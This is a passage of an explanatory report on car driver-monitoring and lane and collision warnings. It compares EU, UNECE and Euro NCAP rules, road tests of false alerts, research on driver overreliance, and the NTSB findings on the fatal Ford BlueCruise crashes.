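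The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks down for too long, at roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level. Looking at the windscreen, the windows or a margin of 10 degrees around them doesn't count. The warning must come after 3.5 seconds of looking down at 50 km/h and above, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. It may come up to 1.5 seconds later under difficult conditions that the manufacturer has declared.

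Because the time limit drops at 50 km/h, a car can travel about 82 metres before the warning is due at 49 km/h, but only about 49 metres at 50 km/h. The limit doesn't get shorter at higher speeds, so a driver doing 130 km/h can cover 126 metres while looking down.

| | EU rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Single long look | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 seconds, from 20 km/h |
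| Repeated glances | No requirement | 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Looking out of a side window | No warning required | Can count as distraction |
| AEB and lane support | No link required | Points for adjusting them |
| Switching off | The warning, the system or either, as the manufacturer chooses | Not with a single brief press |
| Back on | At each activation of the master control switch | At the start of every journey |

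A driver who reads a phone in five two-second glances would not trigger the EU's distraction warning, though manufacturers may add stricter triggers. Unlike the ISA chime, the warning may continue and intensify until the driver looks up. The car may suppress it while another system is warning of an imminent danger.

The Euro NCAP form of muting seems compatible with the EU rule if the driver acknowledges the warning by pressing a control, because drivers are allowed to switch the warning off. If looking back at the road were enough to mute the warning, the manufacturer would find it harder to argue that the system complies, because the driver would not have chosen to switch anything off.

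The Commission requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms but gives no maximum rate. In the approval test, a driver looks at places such as the lap, the passenger footwell and the touchscreen, and the testers record whether the car warns in time, but they do not count false alarms. A manufacturer that is unsure where to set the threshold therefore has a reason to make the system too sensitive.

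The rule is also spreading beyond the EU. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that a UN committee adopted Regulation No. 183, which is based on the EU rule, by 35 votes to none in March 2026.

### How many warnings a camera could prevent

At the median rate in the General Motors test, drivers would get 370 lane warnings per 1,000 miles. If drivers were watching the road during 90% of them, a camera that tracked their attention perfectly would let the car suppress those 333 warnings. The car would keep the 37 given while drivers weren't watching the road, which matter most.

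A real camera makes mistakes. Suppose it classifies attentive drivers as distracted 5% of the time, and distracted drivers as attentive 10% of the time. Per 1,000 miles, the car then gives about 17 needless warnings and 33 useful ones, and suppresses 4 that would have been useful. The driver hears 50 warnings instead of 370, and two-thirds of them come when the driver is looking away, compared with one in ten before.

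These percentages are invented, but they show that even an imperfect camera could remove most needless lane warnings. The calculation leaves out the distraction warnings the camera produces. If the camera adds 320 of those per 1,000 miles, the driver hears as many warnings as before.

Drivers may also dislike well-timed warnings, as several did in the small TriDrive trial. A larger trial could have people drive the same car with and without warnings adjusted to their attention, and record how many needless warnings they get and how quickly they brake in an emergency.

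### Results on the road

For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), the magazine What Car? tested how often driver monitoring gives false alarms. Testers drove each of six new cars twice around a 10-mile loop of rural roads. The driver watched the road as much as possible on the first lap and deliberately looked away for up to five seconds at a time on the second.

| Car | False alerts on the attentive lap | Delay when looking out of the side window | Other results |
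|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-80 | 0 | 3 seconds | Stayed silent during a three-second look at the touchscreen |
| Lexus LBX | 0 | 4 seconds | Warned repeatedly until the driver raised the seat |
| Kia EV3 | 0 | 3 seconds | Told the driver to rest after a single yawn |
| Volvo EX30 | 0 | 3 seconds | Showed small messages on the central screen that vanished quickly |
| MG HS | 2 | 2 seconds | Repeatedly told the driver he or she looked tired after five minutes |
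| Leapmotor C10 | 3 | Not given | Stayed silent during three-second looks at the touchscreen and lap |

Two false alerts in 10 miles is over forty times the rate of false collision warnings in the field test that Lees and Lee cite. One lap is far too short to give a reliable rate, but the MG and the Leapmotor clearly had a problem that the other four cars did not have.

In both cars, one of the false alerts was triggered when the driver looked at the instrument panel to read a different warning. The Volvo's design risks a similar problem, because drivers have to take their eyes off the road to read its messages about looking away.

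Other false alerts came when the driver glanced out of the side window before a manoeuvre or to one side when approaching a junction, as good drivers do all the time. The EU rule doesn't require a warning for looking out of a window, and these glances should have been too short to meet Euro NCAP's threshold of at least three seconds. The manufacturers had apparently made their systems more sensitive than either set of rules requires.

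The Leapmotor warned most often on the attentive lap, yet it gave no alert when the driver looked down for three seconds. A system can therefore annoy attentive drivers without being especially quick to catch distracted ones. The missing alert doesn't show that the car broke the EU rule, because three seconds is within the 3.5-second limit.

Some cars launched since then seem better. In *Overbearing safety tech is annoying, but BMW and Polestar have nailed it*, Auto Express editor Barker writes that the new BMW iX3 and the Polestar 3 were the first cars in many years in which he left lane-keeping on. He credits Euro NCAP's new tests for pushing carmakers in this direction. But in a BYD Seal 6, the monitoring warned him so persistently that he covered the camera. This is one journalist's opinion, though he drives many new cars.

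### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A camera measures where drivers look, which is only indirect evidence of what they are paying attention to. A driver thinking about an argument at work may stare straight ahead and not notice the car drifting. A fixed lane warning would sound, but one that depends on gaze may stay silent.

In the lane-warning example, the car suppressed most of the 333 warnings given while drivers were looking at the road. If 10 of those drivers were lost in thought, it would suppress nine or ten warnings they needed, more than twice the 4 it suppresses by misjudging where drivers are looking. This is a good reason to delay warnings for drivers who seem attentive instead of removing them, at least where a late warning would still leave time to react.

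The camera can also miss phone use. Palao told Autocar that drivers could watch a film on a phone mounted on the steering wheel while the system registers them as looking at the road. Euro NCAP therefore gives 2.5 points for detecting phones in difficult positions, such as high on the steering wheel or held up in front of the windscreen. The EU rule doesn't cover phones held in front of the windscreen, because it excludes the whole windscreen area.

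The opposite mistake is to treat a legitimate glance as distraction. Palao says a system shouldn't warn drivers for things they need to do, such as changing the temperature. Volvo's EX90 has two driver-facing cameras, and What Car? reports that Volvo says the system allows for small eye and head movements, such as a look at the navigation screen.

### When the camera can't see the driver's eyes

Cameras that track only head position miss what Euro NCAP calls "lizard" movements, in which drivers move their eyes but keep facing forwards. "Owl" movements, in which the head also turns, are easier to detect. If something hides the driver's eyes, the car therefore cannot detect a driver who looks down at a phone without moving their head.

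Euro NCAP divides these obstacles into those that the system must cope with and those where it only has to tell the driver that it isn't working:

| Must work | Must tell the driver if it doesn't work |
|---|---|
| Glasses that let through more than 70% of the light the camera uses | Sunglasses that let through less than 15% |
| Face masks | Hats |
| Beards over 15 cm long | A fringe covering the eyes, or thick eyelash make-up |
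| Daylight and near-darkness | A hand at the top of the steering wheel |

The percentages refer to the light that the camera uses, so sunglasses that look very dark may not obstruct an infrared camera. Glasses that let through between 15% and 70% of that light fall into neither category.

The notice must appear within ten seconds, and the car may give it audibly only once per journey. The requirement doesn't specify how AEB and lane-keeping should behave in the meantime. If they use the setting for an attentive driver, a distracted driver in dark sunglasses loses the earlier braking, but the setting for a distracted driver would give an attentive driver in sunglasses needless warnings. Using the ordinary, unadjusted setting would be a reasonable compromise.

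The EU's approval test is easier. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, although the manufacturer may choose to allow them. Manufacturers must also submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, but only within the limits they declare. For some of those limits, a note in the owner's manual is enough.

In the Kia and the Volvo, the camera sits behind the steering wheel, where the driver's arm can block it. Both cars reported the blockage, whereas the Lexus responded to a covered camera as if the driver were inattentive.

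Wrongly classifying a driver as drowsy can affect warnings for much longer than wrongly classifying them as distracted. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, a car that classifies a driver as drowsy has to make AEB and lane support more sensitive, and the driver can't manually reset the sensitivity. If the car can't also detect microsleep and sleep, it has to keep the higher sensitivity until the end of the journey, so mistaking a yawn for drowsiness early in a long drive could lead to hours of extra warnings.

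### Penalties from 2029

In November 2026 Euro NCAP announced that it would take points away from cars that annoy their drivers. Matthew Avery, its director of strategic development, explained the plan to Auto Express in *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026). *Finis les « bips » incessants au volant* (Kim, 2026) reports Avery as saying that cars would lose points if their driver monitoring is far too sensitive or their lane-keeping too intrusive. He compared switching these systems off to disabling airbags or seat belts.

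Kim writes that the starting date is still unknown, but Delacroix (2026) gives it as 2029 in *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores*. Delacroix adds that the ratings will consider how frequent and relevant the warnings are.

Critics point out that Euro NCAP helped create the problem. Baut (2026) notes in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* that Euro NCAP gave points for these systems for years. Delacroix reports that the organisation accepts this criticism, because its old scoring rewarded cars for having warnings without properly assessing whether they were relevant. Barker also criticises carmakers. He says they chose the cheapest way to get the points instead of developing systems that work well for drivers.

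ANCAP rates new cars in Australia and New Zealand and has aligned its criteria with Euro NCAP's. In DRIVEN Car Guide's *Who's to blame for annoying safety tech?*, its chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, says that ANCAP doesn't require beeping or overbearing steering and that manufacturers are responsible for calibrating their cars properly.

The What Car? results support Hoorweg on calibration, since four of the six cars gave no false alerts under the same rules. Euro NCAP's Richard Schram told the magazine that avoiding annoyance takes a lot of driving and fine-tuning on real roads, and that some manufacturers had been cutting corners. Hoorweg is also right that a beep isn't compulsory, since Euro NCAP's protocol accepts a light with a vibration, though not a light alone.

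But this doesn't answer the criticism of the old scoring. If a carefully tuned system and a badly tuned one earn the same points, a manufacturer has little reason to pay for the tuning. ANCAP seems to have accepted this criticism, because it changed its criteria in January 2026. *New ANCAP Rules Target Nagging Beeps, Buttons and Door Handles* (Zurvas, 2026) quotes its new position that a car should leave a driver alone "if the car knows you're attentive". ANCAP now also measures how hard lane support pulls on the wheel, how much effort it takes to override it and how long the driver needs to regain full control.

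Whether the 2029 penalties work will depend on how Euro NCAP measures annoyance. If it only counted warnings, manufacturers could score well by making their systems miss distracted drivers more often. The two laps in the What Car? test suggest a better method, which is to count false alerts while the driver is attentive and, separately, missed warnings while the driver is looking away.

Euro NCAP may already be collecting suitable data in its 1,200-mile road tests. According to Autocar, it fits the test cars with extra sensors inside and out. A car with the MG's rate of two false alerts per 10 miles would produce 240 over that distance, and a car with one every 100 miles would produce 12. Differences that large would be easy to measure and to publish alongside the star rating.

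## Overreliance on systems and on their warnings

If carmakers respond to Euro NCAP's planned penalties by removing most needless warnings, drivers will have better reason to believe the remaining ones, but also less reason to watch for the system's mistakes. A driver whose lane centring has followed every bend for six months may well be looking at the navigation screen when the system misses one.

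### Misuse, disuse and complacency

The usual terms for these problems come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which defines misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. Switching ELK off because it beeps at leftover road markings is disuse, while reading messages because ELK is on is misuse, even if the driver means no harm. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarises research showing that operators often do both. The same driver can easily switch off lane-keeping in town and trust adaptive cruise control too much on the motorway.

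Complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less because it usually works. It develops through ordinary learning, because each time the driver checks the road and finds that the car is handling it, checking seems a little less worthwhile. According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends partly on their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how noticeable its status indicators are.

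A more reliable system can therefore lead to more crashes, if drivers' attention falls faster than the number of failures. Here is an example with invented figures:

| System | Needs the driver to step in | Driver is ready | Failures nobody catches in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | Every 100 miles | 99.9% of the time | 1 |
| Good | Every 10,000 miles | 80% of the time | 2 |

The good system fails a hundredth as often but leaves twice as many failures uncaught. If its drivers were ready 95% of the time, it would leave one uncaught failure in 200,000 miles and be the safer of the two. So the effect of an improvement depends on how attentive drivers remain, which researchers have to measure.

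### Relying on a warning to look up

Overreliance on emergency systems usually means waiting for the warning before checking the road. Safety+Health's *AAA* reports an older survey of more than 1,200 car owners by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Among owners with blind-spot monitoring, which warns of vehicles alongside, 30% at least sometimes relied on it and changed lanes without looking. Among drivers who used rear cross-traffic alert, which warns of vehicles crossing behind a reversing car, one in four sometimes backed up without looking over their shoulder.

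Many owners also overestimated what their cars could do. Nearly 80% of those with blind-spot monitoring didn't know its limitations, or wrongly believed that it could accurately detect cyclists, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed. Since 30% changed lanes without looking, at least about one owner in ten must have both misunderstood the system and changed lanes without looking. A third of owners with AEB didn't realise that it uses cameras or sensors that snow, ice or dirt can block.

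Relying on a warning in this way can still make the driver safer, as long as the warning works. Suppose a driver who always looks makes one dangerous lane change a year, and a driver who relies on the system makes five. If the system catches 90% of them, the second driver still makes one every two years, half as many as the first. But if someone else has switched the warning off, the second driver makes all five without a warning.

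This is most likely in a shared car whose systems keep their last setting, like those IIHS checked at American dealerships. In Europe, the reset at restart largely prevents it for AEB and ELK, but it is unclear whether the reset also prevents it for a muted sound.

The evidence for this kind of overreliance is fairly weak. The AAA figures come from drivers' own reports, and some of these drivers may have skipped the check before they had the system. Maltz and Shinar's simulator experiment, in which more reliable warnings led to overreliance, is better evidence of cause and effect, but it involved only 43 people.

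Crash data suggest that overreliance does limited harm, at least for AEB. The American PARTS study found a 49% reduction in front-to-rear crashes among real drivers, so that figure already includes the effect of any extra carelessness that AEB causes. Overreliance might be one reason why lane systems reduce crashes so much less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Less supervision during assisted driving

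Assisted driving is a harder case because the driver has to supervise the system for hours with almost nothing to do. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars fitted with cameras and recorded how their behaviour changed over a month. In the earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist more than doubled the likelihood of drivers showing signs of disengagement. By then they were also over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

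IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a newer study of 29 volunteers who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers compared three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

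The third group had the newest lane centring and attention reminders, so the updates didn't solve the problem. They may not have caused the higher figure either, because the researchers recruited only frequent highway drivers for that group. With 29 people in three groups, one or two unusual drivers can also shift a result.

Drivers also choose when to turn assisted driving on. If they use it on empty, straight motorways, where they would have checked their phones more anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates its effect. But this can't easily explain why distraction grew over the month, unless drivers began using the system on easier roads.

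The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, reviews several other on-road studies with similar results in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers using assisted driving handled phones and in-car screens more, and their glances away from the road lasted longer. In one study, drivers were considerably more distracted with a later version of a manufacturer's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with the earlier one, as the complacency argument predicts.

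In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes of car, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the make. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more activities unrelated to driving while at the wheel. Marketing and design may explain part of the difference between makes, but people who like the idea of a self-driving car may also be more likely to choose certain brands.

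Other research in the NTSB's review found that drivers can notice a hazard and still not act because they expect the car to deal with it. A driver-monitoring camera would register such a driver as attentive up to the moment of collision.

The evidence that assisted driving reduces supervision is therefore much better than the evidence on emergency warnings. It comes from recorded behaviour, and different teams have found reduced supervision in different cars. It is still unclear how many crashes the lost attention causes. IIHS says the safety effect of many short lapses is hard to measure.

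### Adaptive cruise control and speeding

Drivers may also respond to assistance by driving faster. This is an example of behavioural adaptation, a change in how people drive because of the equipment, which sometimes cancels its benefit.

According to CarSifu, IIHS found that drivers using adaptive cruise control were more likely to speed. With systems such as lane centring included, the researchers estimated a 10% increase in the risk of a fatal crash. Sam Monfort, who led the study, said adaptive cruise control has some safety benefits but drivers might cancel them out by misusing it.

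The 10% is probably a projection from the extra speed, not a count of fatal crashes, so it would leave out benefits such as a longer gap to the car ahead. It is also uncertain how much of the speeding the system causes, because a driver who already wants to do 80 mph on a clear road has good reason to set cruise control to 80. Still, setting a speed once makes speeding steadier and easier, because the driver no longer has to hold the pedal down or keep choosing to go fast.

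UNECE partly addresses this in UN Regulation No. 171. Drivers may choose a speed above the detected limit, but manufacturers may not let them set a standing offset, such as always 10 km/h over. When the detected limit drops below the current maximum speed, the system must adopt it, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change. By contrast, the Ford cars in the NTSB's report let drivers set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above the limit.

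### What is still running after an override

An override of assisted driving can interrupt one function while the other continues. A driver who brakes for a van cancels the speed control but may still feel the steering wheel making small corrections, and could easily assume that the car will also slow down for the next vehicle.

A system's behaviour is less predictable after a driver overrides steering than after an override of speed control, because Regulation No. 171 specifies when speed control resumes but not when steering assistance does. After a driver steers around debris, lane centring may resume by itself in one car but only after a new command in another.

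Suppose it waits, the driver doesn't notice, and cruise control holds the car at 100 km/h. In a gentle bend with a one-kilometre radius, a car that goes straight on is about 1.5 metres off its line after two seconds, enough to put it partly in the next lane. Emergency lane keeping (ELK) might correct this, but Regulation No. 171 allows assisted driving to suppress emergency steering functions while active, so the driver also depends on ELK reactivating in time.

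When a driver switches assisted driving off completely, UNECE avoids the same confusion by forbidding the car to fall back automatically to another system that keeps controlling its speed or steering, such as ordinary cruise control. This rule is easy to remember because the driver does everything after a switch-off, whereas no equally simple rule exists for an override.

For overrides, the regulation relies on the car indicating unambiguously whether the system or each function is active or on stand-by. The system's controls must also be easy to distinguish from those of other systems. Manufacturers can indicate the status with a light, a sound, a vibration or a combination. A small symbol changing from green to grey could be enough, although a driver who has just swerved around something is unlikely to be looking at it.

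Euro NCAP's assessments of assisted driving give some idea of which designs work better. Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving* describes tests of nine cars, in which assessors scored how well each system informs and cooperates with the driver:

| | Porsche Macan | Tesla Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Where the driver sees the status or alerts | Head-up display, in the line of sight | Central touchscreen |
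| When the driver steers | Balances its steering with the driver's | Resists, then disengages |
| Score for assisting the driver | 85% | 30% |
| Score for backup in an emergency | 92% | 94% |

The two cars were almost equal in emergencies, so the difference lies in how they work with the driver. The Tesla also lost points for its name and marketing, so the screen and steering don't fully explain its low score. The scores are expert judgements and don't show how many drivers would misread each display.

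One crash investigated by the NTSB provides a small piece of evidence from ordinary driving that visual alerts can make a driver aware of a mode change. The car had Ford's BlueCruise, which has a hands-free mode and a mode in which the driver must hold the wheel, each with its own symbol. Twice on that trip, the system changed from hands-free to hands-on mode and showed a visual alert, and both times the driver was steering within two seconds. However, the same driver failed to notice a stationary car a few minutes later.

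A simulator experiment could test displays directly. Drivers would override one function, and the researchers would then ask them which functions were still running, or remove the steering assistance in a bend and time the drivers' response. Comparing a symbol alone with a symbol plus a short sound would show whether the sound helps enough to justify adding another one to the car.

### Why attention reminders are different

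An attention reminder prompts the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel. It differs from a lane or collision warning because the driver is the only backup in situations that assisted driving can't handle. ELK still corrects the steering when its beep is muted, but if drivers could mute attention reminders, nothing would check that they were supervising the system.

The rules for assisted driving are therefore almost the reverse of those for emergency systems:

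| | AEB and ELK in European cars | Assisted driving under Regulation No. 171 |
|---|---|---|
| After each start | On | Off, until the driver turns it on |
| Switching off | At least two deliberate actions | Possible at any time, with no minimum number of actions |
| Sound | The driver can mute it | No provision for muting attention reminders |
| Without working driver monitoring | Still available | Can't become active |
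| If the driver ignores the warnings | AEB still brakes and ELK still steers | The warnings escalate and the car stops |

Under the same UNECE regulation, the sound or vibration that announces a new speed limit "may be suppressed permanently by the driver". The regulation has no similar clause for attention reminders, and the omission is probably deliberate.

Drivers who dislike the reminders can stop them by switching assisted driving off and driving the car themselves. This is much better than switching AEB off out of annoyance, because the driver gives up a convenience and, in most cases, goes back to paying attention.

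### Escalation and lock-out

Regulation No. 171 sets separate time limits for hands and eyes. The table shows the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, with the distance a car covers at 110 km/h:

| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, usually with a visual message and a sound or vibration | 153 m |
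| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, at once | 397 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

Manufacturers may act earlier or skip stages. The limits apply above 10 km/h.

The limits for taking both hands off the wheel are longer. The first request comes after five seconds, or up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration follows within ten seconds of that request, and the car must begin to stop within another ten. A driver who watches the road but keeps both hands off the wheel could therefore travel for up to 30 seconds before the car begins to stop.

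Five seconds is a long time to let a driver look away from the road. The EU's separate distraction warning must come after the driver has looked down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, so in a new European car it will often come first. But the driver may be able to switch that warning off, leaving only the five-second limit.

The time limits apply to a single long look away from the road. For repeated short glances, UNECE only requires manufacturers to have a strategy, such as making the driver look at the road for longer before the system counts them as attentive again. It sets no numerical limit like Euro NCAP's, which is a total of ten seconds looking away within thirty seconds.

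The final stage is a lock-out. If a driver's inattention makes the car begin an emergency stop more than once, the system must not turn on again until the car is next started. Manufacturers may be stricter, and in the Teslas that IIHS studied, a single full sequence locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. Business Motoring reports that Euro NCAP criticised the Volvo EX30 for not locking drivers out even after repeated hands-off alerts.

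A lock-out does little harm to safety, because it only removes assistance from drivers who have shown that they won't supervise it. A lock-out wouldn't make sense for AEB, because inattentive drivers need it most.

### What drivers learn from reminders

IIHS also studied how people adapt to the reminders. Fourteen people who had never used assisted driving each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel.

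The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about 32 per 100 miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. Fewer than 2% of the warnings (72) escalated further. Sixteen of those ended in a lock-out, twelve of them involving the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% and escalations fell by 64%, so a reminder in the fourth week was about 70% less likely to escalate. Drivers had learned to respond in time, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. They also looked away and did other things more often during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them.

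Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to turn this into attentive driving. The sample of fourteen people is too small to establish how common the pattern is among Tesla owners, and Tesla has since changed its monitoring. The lesson probably applies to any system that measures a stand-in for attention, because drivers learn to do whatever it measures.

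### The Ford crashes

The NTSB's report, adopted on 31 March 2026, covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, the car warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station, and glanced at the road three times, for about one second in total. The car gave no alert in those five seconds because it counted each brief glance as renewed attention.

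The driver would have counted as distracted under Euro NCAP's limit for repeated glances. The reminders got him to look up, but too briefly to recognise a stopped car.

In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB named overreliance in the probable cause of both the Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes. The case for overreliance as a cause is much stronger in San Antonio, because alcohol and speed alone might have caused the Philadelphia crash.

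The drivers had less backup than they may have thought. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving, because it might misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual didn't mention this. Ford also told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect AEB of that generation to react in such conditions. Drivers can't learn about a limit like this from experience, since thousands of uneventful miles look the same with or without it.

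The measure that protects drivers from false braking also left the car unable to respond to a real obstacle. At high speed the design depends on the driver watching the road, but hands-free driving gives the driver less reason to do so.

Drivers could also switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but NTSB investigators considered this a risk because it removes a layer of protection when drivers may be paying less attention. They recommended that Ford require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. They also asked Ford to make its monitoring detect repeated short distractions.

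European rules don't make clear whether drivers can use assisted driving with AEB switched off. They allow assisted driving to become active only if the car's other safety systems, which include AEB, are "functional". If this means switched on, a driver who disables AEB loses assisted driving too, but if it means only free of faults, European cars could have the same gap as the Ford. The stricter reading makes more sense, and a one-word amendment would settle the question.

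CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* reports that NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 Fords, a step it must complete before it can seek a recall.

### Tesla and the American regulators

Tesla's record is longer. In 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its electric vehicles on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), two large investigations of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assisted-driving system, have followed:

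- In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.
- In March 2026 it escalated another, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that the system may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor.

The second concerns overreliance more directly, because a driver who trusts the system needs to know when its cameras can't see.

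The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving suspected use of driver assistance. One of the latest concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act, citing an NBC News report that identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Tesla says both of its systems require fully attentive drivers.

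The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often it does. People film and share the most striking cases, and 43 videos among millions of cars could reflect either a rare problem or a small sample of a common one.

Official crash counts aren't much better for comparing makes, because manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with assisted driving in use between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the US total. But its cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. NTSB investigators concluded that the database probably doesn't capture all crashes of this kind.

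The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for assisted driving, though the NTSB has asked for both. The NTSB also wants cars to record whether assisted driving was on and which alerts the driver received, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. American regulators therefore mostly deal with overreliance through investigations and recalls after crashes, while the UN rules require manufacturers to show how they prevent overreliance before a car goes on sale.

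### Do more reminders bring back alarm fatigue?

One objection to stricter monitoring is that it adds warnings to cars that already have too many. The Tesla drivers got about 32 reminders per 100 miles. That is close to the rate in the General Motors field test, where drivers got 37 lane warnings per 100 miles and many couldn't stand them.

The usual reply is that escalating warnings spare attentive drivers. Someone who watches the road and holds the wheel should get no reminders, someone who slips briefly should get a quiet one, and only someone who doesn't respond should get a severe alarm.

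Hands-on-wheel reminders depend on how well the sensor detects the driver's hands. About half of the Tesla reminders, or about 16 per 100 miles, came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently without moving it enough for the car to detect. The NTSB report cites a study in which drivers got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles as an example of how differently people use these systems from what manufacturers expect. This appears to be the same study. If so, roughly half of those warnings reflect the sensor's limits more than the drivers' behavior.

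Even so, the drivers didn't show the usual signs of alarm fatigue, and they responded faster after the first week. This is probably because ignoring an attention reminder leads to louder alarms, and eventually the car stops and the driver loses the assistance. An ISA chime stops by itself within five seconds whether or not the driver slows down, so ignoring it has no consequences.

The greater danger with reminders is therefore that drivers will satisfy them without paying attention, rather than stop hearing them. More reminders of the same kind would do little to prevent this. A sensor that detects touch instead of force would eliminate many needless reminders, and a camera system that considers the last half-minute would detect drivers like the one in San Antonio without alerting someone who glances at a mirror.

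Another option is to have the driver and car share the steering. The NTSB report cites research on lane centring that yields to a light steering input. The car follows the lane less precisely, which the driver can feel, and drivers stay more engaged. A low override threshold may therefore reduce overreliance as well as make overriding easier, but shared steering requires hands on the wheel.

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that allow hands-free driving on motorways and let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC considers the change risky. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a further draft from March that would revise how cars detect whether a driver is looking at the road.

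Hands-free driving removes the needless reminders to hold the wheel, but it leaves the camera as the main check on the driver. This will make the requirement on repeated short glances, for which Regulation No. 171 sets no figure, much more important.
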